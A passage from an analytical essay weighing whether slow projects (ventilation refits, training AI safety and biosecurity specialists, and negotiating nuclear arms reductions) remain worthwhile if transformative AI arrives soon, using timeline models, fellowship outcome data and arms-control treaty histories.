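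The participant later put the chance that the cut-off assumption was roughly right at 50 per cent or more, but the chance that it was almost entirely right at far less than 99 per cent. Even if work keeps none of its value in half of the possible futures and a third of it in the rest, r is about 17 per cent, well above the 7 per cent threshold for a refit that the city would complete.

The campaign to abolish slavery supports this point. The British campaigners who organised in 1787 didn't need to predict steam-powered factories to know that freeing people would be good, because freedom is valuable under almost any technology. Industrialisation made their cause more urgent. Mechanised mills in Britain raised the demand for cotton, and the cotton gin of 1793 made it far more profitable to grow cotton with slave labour in the American South. Waiting until the effects of the new machines were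 clear would have given slavery time to expand.

The comparison fails because the transition to advanced AI may be much faster. Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution from about 1760 to 1840, so the campaign took place during that transition. It began in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed the act abolishing slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Campaigners therefore had 46 years to adjust their methods as the economy changed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact than the industrial revolution within a decade. If AI compressed those 46 years tenfold, campaigners would have less than five years.

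Reforms that lasted are also easier to remember than those that didn't. England's Statute of Artificers of 1563 required long apprenticeships in many trades, and Parliament repealed those rules in 1814, after the growth of industry had undermined them. If someone had spent a career in the mid-1700s improving the apprenticeship system, little of that work would have survived. Rules tied to a particular way of working seem more likely to become obsolete than rules that protect people from a lasting harm. A treaty limiting warheads would be worth keeping for as long as warheads were dangerous, but AI might produce new weapons that the treaty didn't cover.

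Humans also remained in charge throughout industrialisation. Parliament could enforce the 1807 ban in 1840 because it was still making the laws. Ord's markers for transformative AI include systems able to take over from humanity, and an old treaty would give little protection if they did.

One participant in the forum exchange gave another reason to doubt that present work can last. They suspected that the best hope of predictably affecting many centuries is technology that can permanently fix values in place, and that AI might produce it soon after the transition. But lasting for centuries is too high a standard for masks, filters and arms treaties. A refit that prevented infections for ten years after the transition would be a success even if it had no influence on the year 2500.

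### If people and institutions set the pace

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions into four quadrants by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between AI's abilities and their effects. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but discount the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology. People in the opposite quadrant understand the obstacles well but treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and try to make the technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work in the missing quadrant, where people take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations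 adapt than on AI's abilities.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the view with medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They take this as a starting point and ask whether reformed agencies and testing by computer simulation could shorten the trials. The view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that in safety-critical areas the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. That lag would apply to hospitals and nuclear forces, which are among the most safety-critical organisations.

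Even a much shorter lag would change the value of slow projects. Suppose the median date for AI that outdoes experts is two years away, and society then takes exactly ten more years to change so much that filters stop mattering. The refit would certainly be finished in time, and would give an expected 2.9 years of service instead of 0.1. The masks would still give more, because they would last their full five years. With a five-year median and the same lag, the refit would give 6.8 years, more than the masks. With a two-year median and a five-year lag, it would give 0.5 years. The result depends heavily on the length of the lag, and nobody has a good estimate of it for clean air or arms control.

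If legislatures, procurement offices and building trades limit how fast society changes, slow work such as the refit keeps its value but also stays slow. Some dangers would not face the same delays, because a terrorist who uses AI to help design a virus doesn't need a regulator's approval, while a city needs budgets, contracts and inspections to defend itself. The period in which AI is dangerous and protection is incomplete could therefore be long, which would raise the value of both a mask stockpile that can be built quickly and a refit that is finished within that period.

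Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of slow institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If an official spent the next five years making it faster to approve vaccines or award building contracts, that slow institutional work could make every later response quicker. Their argument does not support work that merely protects existing procedures.

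Kapoor and colleagues base part of their position on evidence about AI research itself. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, because an assistant can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. The tests are also weak evidence about next year's systems, and the team plans to repeat them regularly. Better results from the agents would not weaken the team's argument about hospitals and ministries, which concerns what happens after AI has become capable.

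### If the break is abrupt

The case for an abrupt break starts from how much thinking AI could soon do. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that human research effort was growing by less than 5 per cent a year. AI systems of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends multiply AI research effort about 25-fold a year. Once AI research effort matched the human total, it would soon be many times larger, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

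To convey the speed, they imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, fields that need slow experiments to speed up less, and people and political institutions to speed up least. They think the period would be dangerous because governments would face decades' worth of new weapons and discoveries while making decisions at roughly their current speed.

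Both sides accept that institutions are slow, but they disagree about whether slow institutions would hold the technology back or be overwhelmed by it. Cotra leans towards the second view. According to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, which republished the interview with Wiblin, Cotra thinks that widespread, self-reinforcing automation may meet fewer bottlenecks than many people expect. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading AI developers believe machines are beginning to speed up their own development. The developers' commercial interests are a reason to treat this claim with caution, though the METR findings in October pointed the same way.

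AI that could automate all white-collar work, as in the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, could redesign a ventilation system in minutes, but people or robots would still have to install it. If robots multiplied quickly, they could finish refitting a city in weeks, and the years already spent on the refit would have mattered only for the protection they provided in the meantime. If robots came slowly, the half-finished refit would be a useful start.

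Some slow institutional work becomes more valuable if transformative AI brings abrupt change. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligent AI would not necessarily speed this up much. Some agreements are possible only before superintelligence arrives. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources it brings to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything, and so agree in advance that the winner will share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign. The chance to set precedents can also end early, since the last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

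The cut-off assumption doesn't cover such bargains because it exempts work that changes how AI arrives. Nuclear and pandemic work can be exempt for the same reason. Officials who have built channels for sharing data on new diseases may use the same contacts and procedures in an AI emergency, and rival powers that have reduced the risk of war between them may find it easier to reach an AI agreement. The benefit is real but hard to measure, and a planner who relied on it would need to show why those channels would help more than work aimed directly at an AI agreement.

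Lifland and colleagues urgently want such an agreement. They call for a pause or substantial slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, ideally starting across the whole industry and followed by an international deal. If they succeeded, there could be time to finish a refit that now looks too slow.

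## Building a field of researchers and policy specialists

Field building was the slow work that the forum commenter was most confident people would give up. A pause in AI development would help it too, because specialists take time to train. People usually become interested in a problem, learn enough to contribute, find a job and then, after some years, gain the standing to lead a team or negotiate for a government. How long this takes depends on what a recruit already knows. A virologist who moves into pandemic planning has already done most of it, and so needs less time than a school pupil.

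### How long each route takes

The quickest routes are fellowships that last a few months. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in AI safety research, with an 18 October deadline for a group starting in January, so a successful applicant finishes about seven months after applying. Pivotal Research runs a nine-week fellowship in London. It closed applications for one group on 3 May 2026 and ended the programme on 28 August, though it offers strong projects up to six more months. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lasts three months and prepares people for AI governance jobs outside research.

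University outreach can work quickly when students are close to graduating. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues describe a student group that placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year, which they call an outlier. Outreach in schools takes much longer. A 17-year-old may need another year of school, four years at university and a year of training and job-hunting before contributing. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), outreach to school and college students is much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045.

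A PhD takes about five years, although many students publish useful research along the way. Mid-career professionals can change direction sooner. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security runs a part-time biosecurity fellowship for people with a relevant higher degree or several years' experience. It chose 25 fellows from more than 270 applicants for 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity*, 2025), and they will attend three workshops over the year.

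New organisations can also grow quickly. Former fellows of MATS, a 12-week research programme in AI safety, helped found Apollo Research in 2023 to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Two years later, the organisation had about 19 staff.

| Route | Time to first useful work | In time, median 12 years | In time, median 5 years | In time, median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fellowship | 7 months | 97% | 92% | 82% |
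| Mid-career retraining | 1 year | 94% | 87% | 71% |
| New organisation | 2 years | 89% | 76% | 50% |
| PhD | 5 years | 75% | 50% | 18% |
| School outreach | 6 years | 71% | 44% | 13% |
| Senior specialist, trained from scratch | 10 years | 56% | 25% | 3% |

The percentages are the chances that the work starts before transformative AI arrives, assuming a constant hazard rate. Leaving retirement aside, they also give a recruit's expected useful years as a share of those for someone who is ready today. If the median arrival time is five years away, a PhD student who contributes nothing before graduating can expect half as many useful years as someone who is ready now.

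The short routes, such as fellowships, take months because they mostly redirect skills that recruits have already spent years learning in other fields. Anthropic doesn't ask for a PhD or published papers, but its successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, cybersecurity and similar fields. Pivotal Research accepts about 3 per cent of applicants. The commenter was therefore right to call field building slow where it means school outreach or most doctorates, but not where it means persuading a cybersecurity engineer to change jobs.

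### Where trained people end up

MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years. It estimates that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly on AI safety or security and about 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups in the field. MATS earlier gave the same 80 per cent for people who graduated before 2025, so the figure doesn't depend on recent fellows who are still finishing projects. More than 35 per cent of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety.

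Such figures probably overstate the programmes' success, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer its surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78 per cent of respondents from the first four MATS programmes were working on AI alignment, some independently. Only 46 per cent of alumni had replied, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could be anything from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90 per cent, if all were.

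Public profiles have a similar weakness. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* finds that around 80 per cent of 647 people from nine fellowships still work in AI safety, based on a quick classification made partly with AI tools. The sample includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. About 11 per cent of those sampled had gone on to another fellowship, which adds months to the route into the field.

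In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 40 and 33 per cent of respondents in the two newest groups had published something since the programme, compared with 64 to 83 per cent in the four groups before them. Nearly everyone in the newest groups said they already worked at an AI safety organisation, so participants seem to find jobs first and publish some months later. Each group had only 10 to 20 respondents, and MATS regards the results as an upper bound.

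Nobody has measured how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from a mentor. New skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one good candidate get a job instead of another.

AI safety training programmes have more applicants than places or mentors. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, when it had places for about 120 fellows and needed about 100 mentors to supervise them. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the programme's organisers, reports that applications are growing 1.8-fold a year but the number of working researchers is growing 1.25-fold. The organiser concludes that the field most needs founders and training programmes. Further outreach would add more applicants than researchers,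 although a larger pool does give programmes a better choice of applicants.

One critic replied that quality had fallen as MATS expanded, and that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The organiser rejected this, citing better technical scores and an acceptance rate that dropped from 33 per cent in 2022 to 4.3 per cent in 2025. They may be describing the same change, since many mentors now look for experimental skill and care less about strategy. If so, the number of researchers is a poor measure of how much attention the field gives its hardest questions.

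*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 500 people work full-time in AI policy, governance and advocacy, and that this number has grown by roughly 30 per cent a year. About 600 more work on technical safety, a group that has grown by an average of 21 per cent a year. These figures are rough. A researcher at one listed centre counted 18 technical staff where the analysis had ten, and a researcher at another thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work.

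### Nuclear and pandemic specialists

The comment was about nuclear war and pandemics, where the recent record is worse. Gross's *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* puts philanthropic spending on reducing nuclear risk at only $40–50 million a year. Gross expects spending to fall further because the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 30 per cent of the total, left the field in 2024. (The foundation estimated its share at about 45 per cent.) The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* describes a final round of grants, part of which would help new and under-represented people enter the profession.

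The main entry routes are also small. The Scoville Peace Fellowship (2025) places recent graduates with arms-control and security organisations in Washington for six to nine months. It has awarded 226 fellowships since 1987, or about six a year, while MATS takes 120 people in one summer. Carnegie Corporation, which calls Scoville a primary entry point into the profession, gave the fellowship a two-year grant in December 2025 that it described as final.

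Governments have lost experience too. *Trump, Laureates Agree* (Liang, Kuramitsu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the US State Department had laid off roughly 1,350 employees in July 2025 and planned to downgrade its work on arms control and non-proliferation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Gross points out that inspections under such treaties trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats, and that rebuilding their expertise will take years. A fellowship can't replace that practice while no such treaty is in force.

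The workforce that builds, maintains and protects American nuclear weapons is far larger. *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026) reports that, of the 62,000 people in the National Nuclear Security Administration and its laboratories and plants, about 18 per cent could already retire and more than half have worked at their site for less than five years. Many parts of the wider nuclear workforce have what a 2022 RAND study called an "age bathtub", with many people near the start or end of their careers and few in the middle. Mid-career staff would normally become senior in the next five years, and hiring graduates can't fill the gap in that time.

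Keeping experienced people is much faster than replacing them. McAllister recommends making it easier for people to move from related fields and finding better ways to record what retiring specialists know. The weapons laboratories and plants also lack suitable contracts for keeping retired experts as advisers, and introducing them could keep expertise available almost immediately. A foundation could also pay an experienced negotiator's salary for two years while no talks are under way. Both measures would make sense even with a median AI timeline of two years.

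People can also move between related problems. Gross recalls that arms-control scholars kept their funding after the Cold War by applying their expertise to non-proliferation, which aims to stop more countries or groups from getting nuclear weapons. A specialist on nuclear command systems could learn enough about AI to advise on automated early warning far sooner than a graduate could learn both subjects.

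Newcomers to biosecurity can find courses and short projects fairly easily, but permanent jobs are harder to get. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advertised 287 biosecurity jobs in 2025. Only 32 were purely entry-level, while 133 asked for at least five years' experience. Even jobs open to junior applicants may go to candidates with more experience than the advertisement requires.

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* is more optimistic about people changing careers, arguing that they can pick up the necessary context. It welcomes experience in government, operations and building new fields. This fits the evidence from AI safety. A software engineer can help an early-warning project fairly soon, though a biology student may need years of training before running a laboratory.

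A workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) found almost nobody working where government and private biosecurity meet. It also described how the White House's interest in leading on biosecurity has repeatedly risen and fallen over nearly 30 years and six administrations. Someone who starts a five-year course when interest is high may graduate when it is low, and experts who lose their jobs then may not return. Steady funding for people already in the field prevents some of that loss and has immediate benefits.

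### The case for growing first

In 2014, when the median expert in one survey put human-level AI at 2040, Ord published *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*. He argued that people trying to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes should spend more of the next decade building capacity and leave more research on particular dangers until later.

Someone who spends ten years researching a distant danger may learn that it was the wrong one, or that others would have dealt with it anyway. Ord called this problem with early research *nearsightedness*, and thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Money, influence and supporters gained early lose less of their value, because people can redirect them when the danger becomes clearer.

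Some work is worth more if it comes early. *Course setting*, or finding a better direction for the whole effort, prevents more wasted work the sooner it happens. Early *self-improvement*, such as taking a degree, gives people longer to use what they gain. *Growth* increases the labour available later, and Ord guessed that an extra hour spent building a movement in its early days could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. Research that needs many serial steps may also have to start early, though Ord was unsure how early, since examples from business suggested a couple of years at most.

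The Forethought note on leverage says that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates it would take 21 to 48 years to grow a hundredfold, and in five years it would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 3. An hour of recruiting could still produce a hundred hours of work within months if it persuaded a skilled person to change jobs, but most of that gain would come from redirecting one person rather than from compounding growth.

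Growth also increases the community's expected size only if it outpaces the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. The community's size is counted as zero after that. If the median time to transformative AI is 12 years, the chance is 5.6 per cent a year, and a community growing by 10 per cent a year gains about 4 per cent a year in expected size. With a five-year median, it loses 4 per cent a year if it grows by 10 per cent, but gains 9 per cent if it grows by 25. With a two-year median, it loses 12 to 22 per cent a year at growth rates between 10 and 25 per cent. These are average rates, and an extra pound spent on growth could do much better or worse.

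In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord gives two examples of compounding. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

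Ord chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded. Estimating the return on starting a movement or a field would also require counting those that collapsed or never grew, which nobody seems to have done. Both examples also took at least a decade. Yet much of the growth in AI governance came late. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 45 researchers listed the subject on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025. The release of ChatGPT probably explains much of this growth, but governments that suddenly wanted advice could get it partly because a few people had started years before.

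In a 2014 essay, Ord recommended more capacity-building for the following decade, which ended in 2024. Ord expected the best career advice to shift over time from building a movement and setting its course, to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. The essay assumed that transformative AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord's median is now 12 years away, so the same reasoning favours more direct work on AI than it did then.

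Nuclear war could happen in any year, and people have studied its causes since the 1940s, so nearsightedness (the difficulty of foreseeing what a future problem will look like) was never a strong reason to postpone direct work on it. The case for training nuclear specialists early depends on how long they take to train and how many the field is losing. Nearsightedness is a somewhat stronger reason to postpone work on engineered pandemics, because nobody knows which new methods AI will give attackers, although defences such as masks work against many viruses.

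### Two models of early and late danger

After publishing the essay, Ord added a reason from Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing direct work sooner. If a danger arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on it, so each of them probably makes more difference. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) developed this idea into two models. He used them to compare work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years of 2015 ("early") with work that would help if it came 20 to 70 years after 2015 ("late").

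The direct-work model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra unit of work is then worth less in proportion to the total. The value of a unit aimed at early AI, divided by the value of one aimed at late AI, is

(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the chance of each case, n is how relevant present work would be, and r is all the work that people will have done before they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and the total work on late AI would be ten times as large as that on early AI. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so an extra unit of direct work was about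 three times as valuable if it aimed at early AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

The growth model assumes instead that work attracts more work, so that raising the total ever done by 1 per cent keeps it 1 per cent higher from then on. The benefit is then the same whenever the solution is needed, and what matters is how much work each problem has already received, h:

(p_early / p_late) × (h_late / h_early)

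The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much past work as early AI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Both results compare early with late AI. The first includes only what the work achieves directly and the second includes only the further work it attracts, so neither compares direct work with field building.

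Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions, expecting the truth to lie between them. The estimates also varied widely. In the direct-work model, combining the lowest figures for each quantity gives 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150.

A five-year cut-off fits the current meaning of "short" better than a 20-year one. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, which makes an early arrival a quarter as likely as a later one. The next table uses Ord's forecast and two constant-hazard forecasts. It changes the other 2015 estimates only in the last column.

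| Forecast | Early ÷ late probability | Direct-work model | Growth model | Growth model, equal past work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 estimates, 20-year cut-off | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Ord in 2026, five-year cut-off | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Median 5 years, five-year cut-off | 1 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Median 2 years, five-year cut-off | 4.7 | 70 | 14 | 4.7 |

The results hardly change under Ord's forecast, because Ord now gives transformative AI within five years about the same probability that the researchers of 2015 gave human-level AI within 20 years. With a five-year median, even the growth model favours early AI unless past work has shifted towards it. Some shift seems likely, since much recent safety research studies current AI systems. The last column shows the growth model's results if early and late AI have received equal amounts of past work.

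The factor of ten for total work still looks reasonable for AI safety. If the field grows by 25 per cent a year, the total work ever done on it becomes about 15 times as large over 12 years, compared with about three times as large at 10 per cent a year.

The growth model has a more serious weakness for anyone planning a training programme, because it includes no delay. In the model, extra effort raises the total work at once, but a real 17-year-old recruit adds nothing for about six years. The model therefore exaggerates how much school outreach would help if transformative AI came within five years. It is more accurate for a fellowship that produces papers within months.

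Cotton-Barratt thought that many of the same considerations would apply to other existential risks. Suppose that the yearly chance of nuclear war is constant and the median date for transformative AI is five years away. Half of the expected danger before the transition then falls within the next five years, so the probability ratio is 1. But people have worked on nuclear risk for decades. If 40 years of steady effort continued at the same level, the total effort after another 20 years would be only a third larger than after another five. The advantage from having fewer people working on the early danger would then be a factor of about 1.3, compared with Cotton-Barratt's factor of ten. If much of the old work is out of date, the advantage would be larger.

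In a growing field, newcomers can leave some later problems to the larger workforce that will follow them. Nuclear policy can't count on having a larger workforce later. Training someone by 2031 would probably be too slow to help if transformative AI comes early. But if it comes late, and specialists are leaving the field faster than others join, that person could matter a great deal.

### New specialists and AI labour

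If AI could do research as well as a new graduate, the value of training new researchers would change. The Forethought note observes that once AI can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting anyone. People who start a PhD in 2027 and finish in 2032 may find that far fewer people are needed for the research they trained to do. The MATS organiser already describes AI as increasingly replacing or supplementing researchers who mainly run and refine experiments, and expects mentors to start valuing knowledge of strategy more highly.

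In the direct-work model, AI labour adds to the total work done before a late arrival of AI. If that total were 100 times the early one instead of ten, Ord's forecast would give a ratio of about 38 instead of 3.8. Human research done now would then be far more valuable in preparing for an early arrival than a late one, since AI would do most of the research if there were more time. This weakens the case for long research training aimed at a late arrival, unless graduates will do something that AI can't.

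AI could also make trained people more productive for a time. If it handled four-fifths of a researcher's tasks almost instantly, the researcher could complete five times as many projects by working only on the remaining fifth. That helps most while there is more useful work than people can do. If only one report were needed, the same AI would reduce the number of people needed to write it.

According to Forethought, a shortage of skilled people will probably limit AI safety work more than a shortage of money if timelines are short. New projects can't train enough staff to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully within a few years. With more time, funders might pay for large amounts of AI labour instead. People who can begin work within a year are therefore especially valuable on short timelines, and some of them could later direct AI labour during the "crunch time" that Cotra expects.

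Nuclear and pandemic policy also depends on jobs that carry legal authority or personal trust. An AI could draft an inspection plan, but two governments would still have to agree on which people or machines could enter a weapons site. A health ministry could use AI to analyse an outbreak, but an official would still be responsible for closing schools. AI is less likely to take over these roles soon, so the case for slow training is stronger for them than for routine research. Experience in these roles also takes the longest to build, so if the median AI timeline is two years, the best candidates are people who already have most of that experience.

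## Major reductions in nuclear arsenals

The forum commenter suggested that short timelines would "maybe" also draw people away from work on major reductions in nuclear arsenals. A reduction between rival powers usually involves many steps that must happen one after another, so extra people or money do little to speed it up.

Leaders must first agree that they want a reduction. Their negotiators then settle the limits and decide what counts towards them. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each warhead on a missile counted as one warhead, but so did each bomber, however many bombs it could carry. Legislatures then have to approve the treaty, which in the United States takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Once the treaty is in force, the two sides take weapons out of service and check each other's reductions. According to the US Department of Defense, New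 START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required a full exchange of data every six months. The last step is to dismantle the warheads, which governments can postpone for decades or skip.

### From first talks to finished cuts

Three treaties between Washington and Moscow show how long the whole sequence can take. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I was the first treaty to require cuts in strategic weapons, the long-range weapons each country aims at the other's homeland. New START later limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads.

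| Treaty | First talks | Signed | In force | Cuts complete | Time taken | Treaty ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Autumn 1980 | December 1987 | June 1988 | May 1991 | 10½ years | August 2019 |
| START I | May 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | December 2001 | 19½ years | December 2009 |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | February 2018 | Nearly 9 years | February 2026 |

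Politics caused most of the delay in the two older cases. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in November 1983 and, as NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative) records, broke off the START I talks the same month. Neither resumed until March 1985. START I was delayed again when the Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it. The breakup left 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). The treaty could not take effect until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined it.

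New START went from first talks to entry into force in under two years, partly because its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I. The United States and Russia also already knew a lot about each other's bases. They had carried out 578 inspections between them in the first seven years of START I, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

The INF Treaty's timeline can also be counted from February 1987, when the Soviet Union dropped its demand to settle other issues at the same time as the missiles. The two sides signed the treaty a little over nine months later and had destroyed 2,692 missiles (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2017) by 1991. Counted this way, the work took just over four years. With a median of five years to transformative AI, a four-year project has about a 55 per cent chance of finishing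 in time, compared with 23 per cent for one that takes as long as the INF Treaty did from its first talks. But a campaigner who starts before the politics have changed also has to count the years of waiting, and can't know how many there will be.

The table also leaves out failures. The United States and Russia signed START II in January 1993, and it never entered into force.

### Storing a warhead and destroying it

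None of the three treaties required either side to destroy a warhead. The INF Treaty eliminated missiles and launchers but let each side keep the nuclear parts, while the two START treaties limited launchers and the warheads assigned to them. A country could therefore meet its START warhead limits by moving warheads from missiles into storage.

Storing warheads helps because nobody can launch a stored one within minutes, by mistake or in panic, but storage is easy to undo. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss how the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its Ohio-class submarines to meet the New START limits, apparently by a reversible method. They also expect that submarines returning to port could go out again with more warheads on each missile.

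Dismantling a warhead means separating its nuclear core from the explosives around it, which only a few specialised plants can do. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Russia has about 1,020 retired warheads waiting to be dismantled and takes apart perhaps 50 to 200 a year. At that rate, clearing the current queue would take about 5 to 20 years. Dismantling does not destroy the nuclear material, and the United States still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads.

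| January 2026 | Deployed | Total military stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 0 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 80 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 0 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 12 | 510 | 0 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 2,442 |

The world total of 12,187 nuclear warheads is down from about 70,300 in 1986, and most of that fall happened in the 1990s. The total is still falling slowly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that the number available for use rose by roughly 130 during 2025, though part of the rise reflects a new assessment of Russia's forces. They think new warheads may soon outnumber the retired ones dismantled each year.

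China has the fastest-growing arsenal, and the US government expects it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. France's president ordered an increase in March 2026, and Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that American and Russian deployments will rise too. A campaign for major cuts would therefore have to stop a build-up first.

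### Two fast reductions

Governments have sometimes cut their arsenals in months. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea. He also took the country's strategic bombers off alert, along with the missiles that START I was due to eliminate. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes bomber crews at an air base in North Dakota taxiing their aircraft out of the alert area the next morning. By that evening the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in more than 30 years.

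A very small group had prepared the plan in three weeks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) quotes Koch, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, stressing that most of the American measures did not depend on a Soviet response. Mikhail Gorbachev nonetheless announced similar steps on 5 October, Bush added more on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin replied for Russia the next day.

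The two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, which NTI calls the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals to date. Koch notes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time in its history. By July 1992 the United States had taken the tactical weapons off its ships and brought home its nuclear artillery shells, but it didn't finish dismantling the shells until 2003.

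Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe a trade-off between speed and durability. Washington and Moscow acted quickly, but without binding terms, data exchange or inspections, neither could check whether the other had kept its word. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a verifiable treaty covering tactical weapons, but the United States wasn't ready for them, and then the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 1991 the CIA calculated that the Soviet pledges covered almost 75 per cent of the country's tactical warheads but doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out, according to a document excerpted by the Center for History and New Media. More than thirty years later, outsiders still have to estimate how many tactical warheads Russia has.

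South Africa went further and gave up its entire arsenal, which consisted of six nuclear devices and a seventh under construction. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme in February 1990, and by September 1991 technicians had taken the devices apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to storage. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a country without nuclear weapons. De Klerk told the public about the programme only in March 1993. International inspectors then examined the sites and production records and found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.

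| Reduction | Time taken | In time, median 12 years | In time, median 5 years | In time, median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tactical withdrawal, 1991–92 | 9 months | 96% | 90% | 77% |
| South Africa's dismantlement | 18 months | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| New START | Nearly 9 years | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| INF Treaty | 10½ years | 54% | 23% | 3% |
| START I | 19½ years | 32% | 7% | 0.1% |

The percentages again assume a constant hazard rate, and a reduction that starts today and takes as long as the earlier one.

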